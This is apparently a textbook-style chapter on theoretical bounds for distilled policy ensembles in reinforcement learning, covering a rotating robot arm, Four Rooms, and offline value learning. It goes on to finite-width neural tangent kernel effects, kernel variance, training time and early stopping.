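The symmetry results of the previous section limit the error in a network's output. In reinforcement learning, the output is an action, and each action changes the situation the agent faces next, so small errors can grow. Weltevrede and colleagues combined Gerken and Kessel's two error bounds, one for missing rotations and one for a finite number of ensemble members, with a result on how errors accumulate. Together, these results limit how much reward an ensemble of distilled policies can lose in conditions it was not trained on.

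### A rotating robot arm

The example is a simulated arm with a shoulder joint and an elbow joint. The shoulder sits somewhere on a circle, and the hand has to reach a target at the circle's centre. The state s consists of the coordinates of the shoulder, elbow and hand relative to the target. A policy π assigns to every state an action, which here consists of the two torques that turn the joints.

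After each step the agent receives a reward r_t. The return of a policy is its expected discounted total,

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. (It has nothing to do with the remainder γ of a network's initial function.) At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

The context is the shoulder's position, which stays fixed throughout an episode. The agent trains on four contexts, 90° apart. In testing, the shoulder can be anywhere on the circle, and the agent gets no further training. The arm always starts in the same pose relative to its shoulder.

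Rotating the whole scene does not change which torques are best, so the optimal policy π* is invariant under all rotations. Every state it visits in a testing context is a rotated copy of one it visits in a training context. The four training contexts are therefore equivalent to one context with full augmentation by quarter turns.

### The theorem

The teacher is any policy that acts optimally in the training contexts. It may act arbitrarily badly elsewhere. Each of N infinitely wide students starts from its own random parameters and trains to convergence, with squared loss, on the teacher's actions in all the states that the teacher visits in the training contexts. The average of their outputs is the distilled policy π̂. Theorem 1 of Weltevrede and colleagues is that in the testing contexts, with probability at least 1 − δ,

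J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ P × (κC₁ + C₂/√N), with P = L_R / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_T(1 + L_π))]

The expression in round brackets bounds the average error in the student's actions, and the prefactor P converts this into a bound on lost return. κ is the coverage gap between the training rotations and all rotations. C₁ and C₂ are averages over the states that the optimal policy visits in testing. C₁ depends on the tangent kernel and the training data, and C₂ also depends on the initialisation variance and δ.

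The three constants in P are Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. If two state–action pairs are a distance D apart, their rewards differ by at most L_R D and their next states by at most L_T D. The student's actions in two states differ by at most L_π times the distance between the states. The theorem requires γL_T(1 + L_π) to be less than 1.

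The theorem compares the student with the optimal policy, so it neither shows nor rules out that the student beats its teacher. Exact copying gains nothing when the teacher is a kernel regression on the same inputs. But this teacher was trained by reinforcement learning, and in new states it can behave quite differently from a new network trained on its actions in the training contexts.

### From rotations to actions to return

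The proof first bounds the error of an infinite ensemble, whose output is the mean prediction μ. Each state s′ that the optimal policy visits in testing is a rotated copy of some training state s. The coverage bound from the previous section implies that μ(s′) and μ(s) differ by at most κC(s′), where C(s′) is the constant for s′.

At the end of training, μ(s) equals the teacher's action in s. The teacher is optimal there, and the optimal action is the same in s and s′, so

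|μ(s′) − π*(s′)| ≤ κC(s′)

A finite ensemble adds a random error. At infinite width, the mean output of its N members in s′ is normally distributed with mean μ(s′) and variance Σ(s′, s′)/N. Weltevrede and colleagues start from the same tail inequality as Gerken and Kessel but solve it exactly. With a failure probability of 5%, their bound on the error is 2.03 standard deviations, close to the exact value of 1.96. For an initialisation variance of 0.06 and a tolerance of 0.05, the ensemble needs 99 members, compared with 117 under the earlier formula. Adding the two errors for a single state gives the expression in round brackets.

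The step from actions to return comes from a 2023 theorem by Maran, Metelli and Restelli on policies that imitate an expert. Its proof begins with an exact identity in which the student's shortfall in return equals 1/(1 − γ) times an average loss. The loss in each state is the return given up by taking the student's action instead of the optimal one, with the student in control from then on in both cases. The average is over the states that the optimal policy visits, so the proof doesn't need to analyze what the student does after it reaches unfamiliar states.

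Suppose the two actions differ by D. The immediate rewards differ by at most L_R D. The next states differ by at most L_T D, and because the student reacts to the state, its next actions can differ by L_π times as much again. The next state–action pairs are thus at most L_T(1 + L_π)D apart, and the same reasoning applies at every later step. With discounting, the total loss is at most

L_R D × [1 + q + q² + …] = L_R D/(1 − q), with q = γL_T(1 + L_π)

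The series has a finite sum only if q is less than 1, which explains the condition in the theorem. Multiplying by 1/(1 − γ) gives the prefactor P.

### How large the bound is

If γ = 0.9, L_T = 0.5 and L_π = L_R = 1, then q = 0.9 and P = 1/(0.1 × 0.1) = 100. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no policy's return can exceed 10, so the bound is informative only if the error in round brackets is below 0.1.

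For 100 members with an initialisation variance of 0.06, the ensemble term is 0.05. For κC₁ we can use the bound of 1.53 from the previous section's case of one training point with four rotations. The limit on the shortfall is then 158. If we replace that bound with the largest change that actually occurred in that case, 0.12, the limit would still be 17. With eight rotations and the actual change of 0.03, it would fall below 10, to 8.

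The bound is weaker for longer horizons. At γ = 0.99, L_T = 1 and L_π = 0.005, the prefactor is about 20,000 and the largest possible return is 100, so an average action error of 0.005 is enough to make the bound vacuous.

### The smoothness condition

The condition on q restricts the theorem more than any other premise. With γ = 0.99 and L_T = 1, it requires 1 + L_π < 1/0.99, so L_π must be below about 0.0101. Such a policy hardly reacts to the state, since moving the state by one unit changes the action by no more than about 0.01. At γ = 0.9 the limit rises to about 0.11. If L_T is 1.02 and γ is 0.99, q exceeds 1 even for a policy that always takes the same action.

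Values of L_T well below 1 would help, but they require different states to become alike rapidly whatever the agent does. If zero torque leaves the arm where it is, two different positions stay equally far apart, so L_T is at least 1.

The teacher in the main arm experiment is far from satisfying the condition. It follows a handwritten rule that applies torques of (−2, 2) for the first 12 steps and (2, 2) afterwards. A student that reproduces this must change the first torque by 4 between two successive states. To keep L_π at 0.01, those states would have to be 400 units apart, but the reward in this task is scaled for distances of up to about 2. Measuring torque in larger units makes L_π smaller but can make L_T larger. If the switch in torque shifts the arm's next position by about as much as the arm moves in one step, q is at least about 2 in any units.

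Some policies fail the condition even though their errors shrink to zero. Suppose a position on a line changes from s to s + a, and the policy is a = −s/2. The agent halves its distance from zero at every step, so two nearby starting points converge. But L_T = 1 and L_π = 0.5, so q = 1.49 at γ = 0.99. The proof adds the effect of the state to the effect of the action, as if the policy's reaction always made an error larger, but here the reaction makes it smaller. A bound that used the combined effect, a factor of 0.5 per step, would apply here.

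### The other premises

The reward must also be Lipschitz. In the experiment, it jumps to 1 when the hand reaches a small area around the target, and the agent also gets a small reward whenever the hand gets closer than it has been in that episode. Weltevrede and colleagues chose this reward because it helped train the teacher, and they mention the inverse of the distance to the target as a smooth alternative. Its slope is one over the distance squared, so L_R is about 100 if the episode ends at a distance of 0.1.

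The proof uses the teacher's optimality in training twice, to ensure that the student's targets are correct and that the states in the data are those the optimal policy visits. Small errors in the targets are easy to accommodate. If the teacher makes the same error e in all four rotated copies of a state, the students copy it, which adds e to the error in round brackets, and the prefactor then multiplies it. With P = 100, an error of 0.01 in the teacher's actions can reduce the return by up to 1 unit. Wrong states are harder to handle, because an optimal agent in a testing context may then pass through states that have no counterpart in the data.

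The teacher must also visit only finitely many states in training, because otherwise there is no finite kernel matrix to invert. The arm meets this requirement with a fixed starting pose and no randomness. The theorem further assumes that the action is a single number. The arm needs two torques, but applying the argument to each torque separately resolves this difference. The theorem also assumes that the parameter gradients vary smoothly with the input, which is not true of the ReLU networks used in the experiments.

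### From one state to an average

The proof also has a gap. The bound on the ensemble's random error holds with probability 95% in any one state, but the theorem applies it to an average over all the states that the optimal policy visits. The 5% of ensembles that exceed the bound can differ from state to state, so the probability that an ensemble stays within the bound in every state may be much lower than 95%.

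Markov's inequality closes the gap. Let D be the average of |π̂(s) − μ(s)| over those states, for one particular ensemble. The optimal policy determines the states, so they do not depend on how the students' parameters were drawn. The expected value of D is therefore the average of the expected errors in the single states, which for normal variables is 0.80v/√N, where v is the average initialisation standard deviation. A quantity that is never negative exceeds 1/δ times its expected value with probability at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, then,

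D ≤ 0.80v/(δ√N)

The rate is still 1/√N, but the dependence on the confidence level is much worse. At δ = 0.05, the constant rises from 2.03 to 16, so the same guarantee requires about 60 times as many ensemble members.

Most of this loss is avoidable. In any single state, the 5% of ensembles with the largest D have an average error no higher than that of the 5% that are worst in that state, which is 2.34 standard deviations for a normal variable. Averaging over states shows that the 5% with the largest D have a mean D of at most 2.34v/√N, so D is below this value for the other 95% of ensembles. With this constant, the repaired statement requires only about a third more members than the original.

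### A bound without the ensemble term

The premises of Theorem 1 allow a shorter argument, and it leads to a different conclusion about ensembles. At the end of training, every student matches the teacher exactly in every training state, and so does their average, whatever N is. Any state s′ that the optimal policy visits in testing lies within a distance κ|s′| of a training state in which the same action is optimal. The distilled policy changes by at most L_π per unit of distance, so

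|π̂(s′) − π*(s′)| ≤ L_π κ |s′|

This holds with certainty for any number of students, and it requires neither the tangent kernel nor infinite width. When γ = 0.99 and L_T = 1, the smoothness condition requires L_π to be below 0.0101, and with four training rotations the action error in a state of length 1 is below 0.008. In the earlier example with L_π = 1, the bound is 0.77, which is half the borrowed value of κC₁ and includes no additional term for ensemble size.

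Theorem 1 therefore does not by itself justify training an ensemble, because its guarantee for any policy smooth enough for the theorem to apply does not involve N. Averaging may still help by making the policy smoother, since the members' random slopes partly cancel, but the theorem takes L_π as given and does not describe how it changes with N. In the infinite-width limit, an ensemble is also not needed to obtain the mean prediction μ, because a single centred network, whose output starts at zero, produces it.

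### What survives at finite width

The return step doesn't assume that the policy is a network, so it applies to any policy that meets the smoothness condition. The shorter argument requires a student that fits the teacher's actions and has a known L_π. If the fit is imperfect, the bound increases by the average training error, provided the average weights the training states in the same way as the states they represent.

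The original argument through the mean prediction also has a finite-width version. Nordenfors and Flinth's version of the coverage bound gives the term in κ. For a finite ensemble of independent members, the expected value of D is at most v/√N whatever the members' distribution, where v now stands for their actual average standard deviation. By Markov's inequality, D is then at most v/(δ√N) with probability at least 1 − δ.

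So both terms of the bound still depend on κ and N in the same way, but nobody can calculate their constants without first training networks. Even then, samples give only an estimate of how steep a function is over the whole range of states.

### Experiments with the arm

Weltevrede and colleagues distilled the handwritten teacher into ReLU networks with three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units, far from any infinite-width regime. They repeated each experiment 20 times. The returns include 1 for reaching the target and small rewards for progress toward it, so they mostly reflect how often the hand reaches the target.

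| Students averaged | Training rotations | Return in training | Return in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.17 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 4 | 1.17 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 4 | 1.17 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.17 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 8 | 1.16 | 1.11 |

Larger ensembles and more rotations both raised the test return, which is consistent with the theorem. Rotations had the stronger effect, since one student trained on eight rotations did better than an ensemble of a hundred students trained on four.

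The shape of the improvement fits the bound less well. If the shortfall followed a constant plus a multiple of 1/√N, about three quarters of the gain from 1 to 100 students would come from the first ten. In the experiment, the first ten gave 0.08 of the 0.20 gain, or 40%. The standard errors are 0.02 to 0.03, so chance could explain part of the discrepancy. Going from two rotations to four halved the shortfall from 1.17, from 0.78 to 0.39, while κ fell by a similar proportion, from 1.41 to 0.77. Going from four to eight cut the shortfall to 0.06, although κ only halved again. An upper bound on the shortfall does not have to change at the same rate as the shortfall itself, and the return here depends on whether the hand reaches its target, which can change abruptly when the action error crosses some threshold.

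These results support the direction of the theorem's two recommendations but do not show how large the bound is. Weltevrede and colleagues did not calculate C₁, C₂ or the Lipschitz constants, and L_R is infinite if the reward function is discontinuous. They acknowledge that lowering an upper bound does not guarantee an improvement if the bound is too large to be meaningful, and they give this as a reason for running the experiments.

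Simpler explanations would also account for the direction of the results. Averaging removes random error from almost any unstable predictor, and training on more shoulder positions shortens the distance to the test positions. Testing one student as large as the whole ensemble, or one whose output starts at zero, would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the experiments include neither.

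A variation on the task tested whether symmetry as such matters. This time the arm's starting pose differed between contexts, so the four training contexts were no longer rotated copies of each other. The teacher was a reinforcement-learning agent trained on the full range of contexts, and one student was distilled from each of three datasets:

| Trajectories in the data | Return in training | Return in testing |
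|---|---|---|
| The four training contexts | 1.20 | 0.39 |
| The same, plus 12 that complete the quarter-turn symmetry | 1.11 | 0.48 |
| The same, plus 12 from random starting poses | 1.14 | 0.49 |

Random poses helped the student as much as those that completed the group. More varied data improved the student, but κ only measures coverage of a symmetry group, so it cannot explain the gain from the random poses. Weltevrede and colleagues conclude that, in practice, a student should learn from as many different states as possible, whether or not they form a group.

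### Four Rooms

The second environment, Four Rooms, does not satisfy most of the premises. An agent on a grid turns left, turns right or moves forward until it reaches a goal in one of four connected rooms. The contexts differ in the positions of the doorways and the goal, and in the agent's starting position and direction. No symmetry relates the 200 training contexts to the 200 testing contexts. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

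The teachers were trained with Explore-Go, which begins each training episode with a period of pure exploration so that the agent learns from more varied starting states. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2026) describes the benefit of extra states as extending to some that are irrelevant to the training contexts. The teachers were imperfect, with an average return of 0.92 in training and 0.74 in testing.

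Students learned the teacher's action probabilities on one of three datasets of 500,000 states. The first contained the teacher's ordinary trajectories. For the second, an exploring policy moved the agent for up to 50 steps before the teacher took over, and the dataset included only the teacher's part. The third was split evenly between the teacher's trajectories and states from pure exploration.

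Ensembles that averaged ten students reached 0.92 in the training contexts with every dataset. In testing, these ensembles beat a single student on all three datasets, in one case by 0.84 to 0.72. Students trained on either of the two more varied datasets did better than those trained on the teacher's ordinary trajectories. With the second dataset, the ensemble did significantly better than the teacher. Collecting that dataset added only about 12% to the environment steps used to train the teacher.

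This result is useful in practice because it shows an improvement on the teacher, not only a smaller gap to the optimum. It is a weak test of the theorem, because κ is undefined without a symmetry group and the teacher is not optimal. The comparison is also between ten networks and one teacher. Averaging ten separately trained teachers might have improved performance too, though training them would have taken far more compute.

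In behaviour cloning, students learn from recorded actions instead of the teacher's probabilities. Half of the actions in the mixed dataset came from aimless exploration. A single student trained on this dataset had a test return of 0.15 and an ensemble of ten had 0.20, although the ensemble reached 0.91 in the training contexts. Averaging did little to reduce the error because all the members had learned it from the same bad targets. Students distilled on the same states did far better because the teacher supplied sensible targets for every state.

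### Distilled value functions

An agent with only a few possible actions can estimate the value of each, meaning the return it expects after taking that action, and choose the action with the highest value. In a 2026 paper, Weltevrede and colleagues extended their analysis to networks that learn these values from a teacher. They studied offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns only from a fixed dataset. Offline algorithms often deliberately underestimate values, a practice called pessimism, because if an action is missing from the data, the agent cannot correct an overestimate by trying it. Other researchers had suggested that too much pessimism harms generalisation.

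The training contexts again come from a finite subgroup of a symmetry group. An infinitely wide network learns pessimistic values that still rank an optimal action first in every training state. Suppose these values are the same for rotated copies of a state, and the highest value of any optimal action exceeds the highest value of any suboptimal action by at least a certain threshold. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the network's policy is optimal in the testing contexts. The threshold does not depend on how pessimistic the values are.

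When an agent chooses the action with the highest estimated value, sufficiently small errors do not change its choice. If two actions have values of 1.0 and 0.7, errors below 0.15 in each cannot reverse their order. An agent that takes an optimal action in every state stays on an optimal path, so errors do not accumulate and the theorem does not need a condition like γL_T(1 + L_π) < 1. The theorem also covers a single network. The proof uses the infinite ensemble only as a reference point and bounds how far one network can deviate from it.

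Pessimism can be harmless, for example when the penalty is uniform. The mean prediction μ is linear in the targets, so subtracting the same number from every target subtracts the same function from the predicted value of every action, and the ranking of the actions does not change.

The weakness of this theorem is its threshold. In a task with a single reward of 1 at the goal and γ = 0.99, wasting one step lowers the return by 1%. The value of the best action can then exceed that of the next best by as little as 0.01, so the network has to predict every value to within about 0.005. Below the threshold there is no guarantee, whereas the bound for policies weakens gradually.

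Weltevrede and colleagues prove a second theorem, about pessimism that breaks the symmetry. For certain tasks, there are two sets of values that both give optimal behaviour in training, one mildly pessimistic but asymmetric and the other far more pessimistic but symmetric. Only the symmetric values also give optimal behaviour in testing. Such asymmetry can easily arise offline. If the data include a good action for three positions of the shoulder but not for the fourth, only the fourth position gets the penalty.

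They trained finite networks on both kinds of values in the arm task, 50 times for each setting. With symmetric values, test returns stayed close to optimal once pessimism exceeded a certain level, even when pessimism was ten times the largest possible return. Returns were lower with very little pessimism, which may be due to the threshold, if the penalty widened the best action's lead. With asymmetric values, returns were never higher than with symmetric ones, and they fell as pessimism increased.

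Weltevrede and colleagues conclude that offline agents should enforce symmetry when they derive a policy from the learned values, by penalising the policy for acting differently in rotated copies of a state. The usual practice is to add rotated copies to the dataset and train as before. On the arm task, the penalty gave the best generalisation with both offline algorithms they tried.

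## Realistic width and finite training time

The bounds for students and ensembles describe infinitely wide networks, and most assume that training has converged. Real layers have a few hundred or a few thousand units, so the network's tangent kernel varies with its random initial weights and changes as it trains. Real training also stops after a finite time, which leaves an error that extra width does not remove.

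### How much the initial kernel varies

In a network with one hidden layer, the initial kernel scatters around its infinite-width value by an amount proportional to 1/√m. Depth adds to the scatter. Each layer changes the squared length of the signal by a random factor, with a relative error of order 1/√m, and the factors of successive layers multiply. After L layers the logarithm of the product has a variance of order L/m, so the ratio of depth to width matters more than width alone. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that in fully connected ReLU networks

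E[Θ(x, x)²] / E[Θ(x, x)]² ≈ exp(5L/m)

up to constant factors. The ratio would be 1 if every network had the same kernel.

Seleznova and Kutyniok (2022), in *Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit*, derived the exact ratio for networks whose depth and width grow together. The table converts this ratio into the standard deviation of Θ(x, x) as a share of its mean, assuming the usual ReLU initialisation, with weights of variance 2/m, and inputs with m coordinates.

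| L/m | Example | Relative standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 layers of 1,000 units | 15% |
| 0.1 | 50 layers of 500 units | 51% |
| 0.5 | 100 layers of 200 units | 171% |
| 1 | 100 layers of 100 units | 471% |

Simulations matched the theory closely at widths of 100, 200 and 500, with 500 random initialisations per architecture. If the initial weights have smaller variance, the scatter vanishes in the limit, but the gradients shrink exponentially with depth.

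Some of the kernel's variation across random initializations is harmless. If one draw of the weights multiplies the whole kernel by 1.5, the network learns 1.5 times as fast and its mean prediction converges to the same function. We cannot tell from the variance of Θ(x, x) at a single input how much of the variation is this kind of rescaling and how much is change in the kernel's shape, which does alter the final predictions.

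### How far the kernel moves

Hanin and Nica also calculated the average change in Θ(x, x) in the first step of training on x. For inputs with d coordinates, the relative change is of order L²/(md) × exp(5L/m), times the learning rate. This change shrinks as 1/m at fixed depth, but it does not shrink if depth, width and d all grow in proportion, so the kernel can change from the first step even at infinite width.

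Huang and Yau (2019), in *Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks and Neural Tangent Hierarchy*, followed the kernel through later training, for smooth activation functions, fixed depth and squared loss averaged over the n examples. In their units of time,

dΘ(x, x′)/dt = −(1/n) Σ_j Θ₃(x, x′, x_j) (f(x_j) − y_j)

The third-order kernel Θ₃ measures how Θ(x, x′) responds to a correction at x_j. Θ₃ changes through a fourth-order kernel in the same way, and the hierarchy continues indefinitely. At initialisation, the third- and fourth-order kernels are both of order 1/m, up to logarithms. After time t, Θ₃ is therefore at most of order (1 + t)/m, and Θ changes no faster than that. Earlier proofs bounded the change only by order 1/√m, although experiments suggested 1/m.

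The same estimate explains the width their convergence theorem requires. By a large time t, each entry of the n × n kernel matrix has changed by at most about t²/m, so the matrix's eigenvalues have changed by at most about nt²/m. The proof requires this change to stay below the smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, until training has converged, which takes a time of order n/λ_min. Substituting this time for t gives a required width m of order (n/λ_min)³.

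### Widths in proofs and in practice

For 45,000 training images and λ_min = 1, that formula requires about 9 × 10¹³ units per layer. The least demanding bound in the earlier table, which grows as n^2.5, requires about 4 × 10¹¹. The fully connected networks in the next experiment have 2,048. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi, 2023) cites a result by Bowman and Montúfar that lowers the requirement to roughly n if training stops early enough, which is still 22 times the width of those networks.

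These widths are sufficient but not necessary, so a narrower network may still follow the theory. Wenger and colleagues therefore directly measured one of the conditions, which comes from a proof that natural gradient descent, a faster variant of gradient descent, converges quickly. The condition requires that the parameter gradients hardly change anywhere within a certain ball around the initial weights, with a score for this change of at most 1/2.

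With only 16 training points and one hidden ReLU layer, the score was still above 1/2 at a width of ten million. The theory explains this slow progress. The change in the gradients shrinks as m^(−1/6), where m is the width, so halving it takes 64 times the width. A ten-layer wide residual network (WideResNet) missed the target by many orders of magnitude on 400 CIFAR-10 images, and using more images made the score worse.

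The kernel formulas may still predict well even if this test fails. The radius of the ball is three times the longest distance the linearised network could need to travel, so the gradients may change much less along the actual path.

In the first of two further tests of behaviour, an algorithm repeatedly chose among several actions, using a network's predicted reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. At widths of 100 and 1,024, the formula from kernel theory made the bonus so large that the algorithm explored almost all the time and often did no better than choosing at random. A small constant bonus worked best. Anyone who uses the constants in the ensemble bounds to choose an ensemble size runs the same risk.

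In the second test, networks learned several tasks in sequence. Kernel theory suggests that wider networks should forget less of the earlier tasks, and shallow networks did. WideResNets seemed to do so as well when trained for only a few epochs per task, but the short training made them look closer to the kernel regime than they were. When Wenger and colleagues trained them to high accuracy, the benefit of width disappeared, and their weights moved a long way even at widths beyond those in common use.

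### Networks against their own limits

Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues (2020), in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*, compared finite networks with their exact infinite-width versions on CIFAR-10. They trained on 45,000 images with squared loss and a small constant learning rate. The fully connected network had three layers of 2,048 units. Two convolutional networks had eight layers of 512 channels; one then flattened its feature maps, and the other pooled them by averaging each map over the image. The table gives test accuracy in the NTK parameterisation.

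| Network | One | One, centred | Average of 64 | Infinite width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 46.2% | 51.7% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Fully connected, linearised | 48.6% | 52.1% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Convolutional, flattened | 60.7% | 58.1% | 71% | 66.8% |
| Convolutional, flattened, linearised | 55.8% | 58.9% | 65.5% | 66.8% |
| Convolutional, pooled | 80.6% | 81.7% | 85% | 77.0% |

For the fully connected network, averaging closes almost the whole gap to the infinite-width kernel, so the gap is mostly variance. A single centred network would match the average at infinite width, but at width 2,048 it closes less than half of the gap. The linearised network falls short by a similar amount, even though its kernel is fixed during training. Most of the remaining six points must therefore come from the randomness of the initial kernel, which averaging removes but centring does not.

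The convolutional results have a different explanation, which is that nonlinear training changes the network's kernel and can make it suit the task better. The average of 64 flattened networks beats the infinite-width kernel by more than four points, but the average of their linearised versions falls short of it. Even a single pooled network beats its infinite-width limit. In these comparisons, the kernel had the advantage of a ridge penalty tuned on validation images.

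Common training practices widen the difference. Weight decay usually penalises the weights' distance from zero, not from their initial values, so it pulls even a very wide network away from its linearisation. Together with early stopping, it raised the flattened network's accuracy from 60.7% to 75.9%. Learning rates too large for the linearised network also move the network away from its linearisation, and they raised the pooled network's accuracy by about two points.

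Extra width can remove the advantage of weight sharing in a convolutional network. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, so shifting its input shifts its output. In the infinite-width limit of the flattened network, weight sharing has no effect on the predictions. When Lee and colleagues shifted the test images, a wide flattened network lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected one. A narrower network with weight decay lost much less.

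### When width starts to limit learning

Adding data lowers the error of an infinitely wide network, but it does not remove the variance caused by a finite network's random kernel. In *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022) looked for the number of examples at which this variance accounts for most of the error.

The inputs were random points on a sphere, and the target was a polynomial in one direction of the input. For each setting, they trained 400 ReLU networks, one for each combination of 20 training sets and 20 initialisations. They centred every network to remove the contribution of its random initial function. In the main experiments, the networks had three layers and a width of 1,000, and a scale factor on the output controlled how close the networks stayed to the kernel regime.

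Networks that stayed in the kernel regime always had a higher error than the infinite-width kernel, and the gap became noticeable as the training set grew. Averaging over 20 initialisations brought their error close to the kernel's. For width m and n training examples, the excess error is of order 1/m, while the infinite-width error falls as 1/n² for these targets, so the two are equal when n is of order √m. Atanasov and colleagues defined the onset of the variance-dominated regime as the point where averaging would remove half of the error, and the measured onset grew as √m. Quadrupling the width therefore only doubles the number of examples at which variance begins to dominate.

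The exponent depends on the task. If the infinite-width error falls as n^(−β), width m starts to limit learning at about m^(1/β) examples. When the error falls as n^(−1/2), as in the noisy regression bounds with β = 1/2 and γ = 1 in the earlier notation, that is m², or a million examples at width 1,000 if we ignore constants. Width limits learning soonest on easy targets, where more data would otherwise reduce the error quickly. Atanasov and colleagues also trained WideResNets on CIFAR, and there too the networks nearest the kernel regime gained most from averaging.

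As with the random-feature models earlier, even an infinite ensemble does not exactly reproduce the infinite-width prediction, because the average of an inverse kernel matrix differs from the inverse of the average. Kernel fluctuations of order 1/√m shift the mean prediction by order 1/m. In a test with networks of width 100, averaging the kernels and then doing one regression gave a lower error than averaging the outputs. The advantage was clear in the kernel regime and negligible for networks whose kernels changed a lot.

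### How long convergence takes

Increasing the width does not shorten training. The error along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ falls to 1% of its initial value when exp(−ηλt) = 0.01, or ηt = 4.6/λ. In the two-point example, this happens at ηt = 3.1 for the labels (1, 1) and at ηt = 9.2 for (1, −1).

The step size η has to stay below about 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. Reducing the error in a component with eigenvalue λ to 1% of its initial value therefore takes at least about 2.3 × λ_max/λ steps when λ is much smaller than λ_max. For the 512 handwritten digits whose top eigenvalues Jacot and colleagues computed, the second component needs about 100 steps, and all but one of the others need more.

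Pooling makes this much worse. According to Lee and colleagues, it increases the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue by a factor of 1,024, the number of pixels in the image. After more than ten million steps, their linearised pooled network was still below 90% training accuracy and had about 70% test accuracy. The infinite-width kernel reached 77% test accuracy, because solving a linear system directly gives its result for infinite training time (t = ∞). A formula for converged training can therefore describe a network that cannot in practice be trained to convergence.

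### The residual for a distilled ensemble

Let z be the teacher's outputs on the n training inputs, and let N infinitely wide students train on them with squared loss for a time t. The mean prediction that Gerken and Kessel use for their ensembles, with z in place of the labels, splits into its converged value and a residual:

μ_t(x) = μ_∞(x) − r_t(x), with r_t(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ⁻¹ exp(−ηΘt) z

The residual is the inner product of the gradient at x with the part of the weight change that training has yet to make. It is at most the product of their lengths, so

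|r_t(x)| ≤ √Θ(x, x) × √(Σ_i exp(−2ηλ_i t) (e_i·z)²/λ_i)

where e_i are the unit eigenvectors of Θ. Replacing every λ_i in the exponent with λ_min gives the simpler but weaker limit exp(−ηλ_min t) √(Θ(x, x) zᵀΘ⁻¹z), in which the label cost of the earlier risk bounds reappears.

If g(x) is the teacher's output at a new input, then with probability at least 95% the students' average satisfies

|f̄_t(x) − g(x)| ≤ |μ_∞(x) − g(x)| + |r_t(x)| + 1.96 √(Σ_t(x, x)/N)

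In the two-point example, if the teacher's outputs are (1, 1) and training stops at ηt = 2, the residual at the midpoint is 0.054. The bound that uses separate eigenvalues is 0.057. The bound that uses only λ_min is 0.42, because it applies the slowest pattern's decay rate to all of z.

On the training inputs, the residual is exp(−ηΘt)z. If the students stop training early, a bound for distilled policies has to add this residual to its action error. With the prefactor of 100 from the previous section, a residual of 0.01 can reduce the return by one unit. The residual falls to 0.01 at ηt = 3.1 if the teacher's two actions agree and at ηt = 9.2 if they are opposite.

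Early stopping also makes the ensemble useful, which it was not in the shorter version of the policy bound, where every student had converged. At ηt = 2, the students' outputs in the training states still vary with a standard deviation of 0.12, and averaging ten students reduces this to 0.04. Students whose output starts at zero would not vary in this way.

Ji and Zhu's bound on the transfer risk needs little change to cover a student that stops training early. The proof works for any angle between the student's weight change and the oracle's, so the bound only has to use the angle at the stopping time. Suppose the teacher's outputs are (1, 0) and the student's output starts at zero. At ηt = 2, the student's weight change points 11° away from its converged direction, which adds at most 11° to the angle in the bound. If the teacher's outputs are (1, 1) or (1, −1), stopping early shortens the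 weight change without changing its direction, so the student classifies every input as it would at convergence.

A finite network adds its own errors to those in the formula. They respond to different remedies:

| Source of error | Greater width | More members | Longer training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random initial function | Remains | Variance falls as 1/N | Remains on new inputs |
| Random initial kernel | Variance falls as 1/m | Variance falls as 1/N | Remains |
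| Change of the kernel | Falls as 1/m at a fixed time | Its mean effect remains | Can grow |
| Unfinished training | Remains | Remains | Falls as exp(−ηλt) |
| Unsuitable limiting kernel, too few examples, missing rotations | Remains | Remains | Remains |

The rates in m assume a fixed depth and training set, and the rate for the kernel's change also assumes smooth activation functions. The last two rows show why neither a wider network nor a larger ensemble can make up for a short training run or poor data.

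### Stopping early on purpose

A residual can be useful when the labels contain noise. Stopping training at time t keeps a fraction 1 − exp(−ηλt) of a component with eigenvalue λ, and a ridge penalty c keeps λ/(λ + c). If c = 1/(ηt), both fractions are close to ηλt for small eigenvalues and close to 1 for large ones. At ηλt = 1, early stopping keeps 0.63 of the component and the ridge penalty keeps 0.50.

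In the earlier self-distillation example, the noiseless labels lie along (1, 1) with length 1, and each observed label has noise of variance 1. Training to convergence fits all the noise and gives an expected squared error of 2. Stopping at ηt = 0.4 gives 0.54, slightly lower than the 0.55 from the best ridge penalty. If the signal has length 3, the best stopping time is about ηt = 1.25, because stopping at 0.4 would lose too much of the signal. The best stopping time depends on the strength of the signal relative to the noise, so practitioners find it with validation data.

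Lee and colleagues used image data to compare early stopping with adding a penalty, evaluating the kernel formulas at different training times and penalty strengths. Validation error followed nearly the same curve for early stopping as for a penalty inversely proportional to the training time, and combining the two methods usually gave the best result.

Early stopping is less useful when a student is trained on a good teacher's outputs, because they contain less noise to overfit. It can still help if it keeps the student from learning the teacher's errors, as in the weak-to-strong examples.

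### The order of the limits

The basic infinite-width theorem fixes a training time and then lets the width grow, so it doesn't guarantee that a network of fixed width stays close to the kernel prediction however long it trains. Huang and Yau estimate the change in the kernel as t²/m, where t is the training time and m is the width. At t = 10, this estimate falls from 0.1 to 0.0001 as the width grows from a thousand to a million, but at a width of a million it reaches 1 when t = 1,000. The estimate holds only up to times of nearly √m, which is about when it stops being small.

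With squared loss and a positive λ_min, the order of the limits does not matter for a sufficiently wide network. Its weights move only a finite distance, so the 2019 theorem of Lee, Xiao and colleagues on linearised networks holds for all training times.

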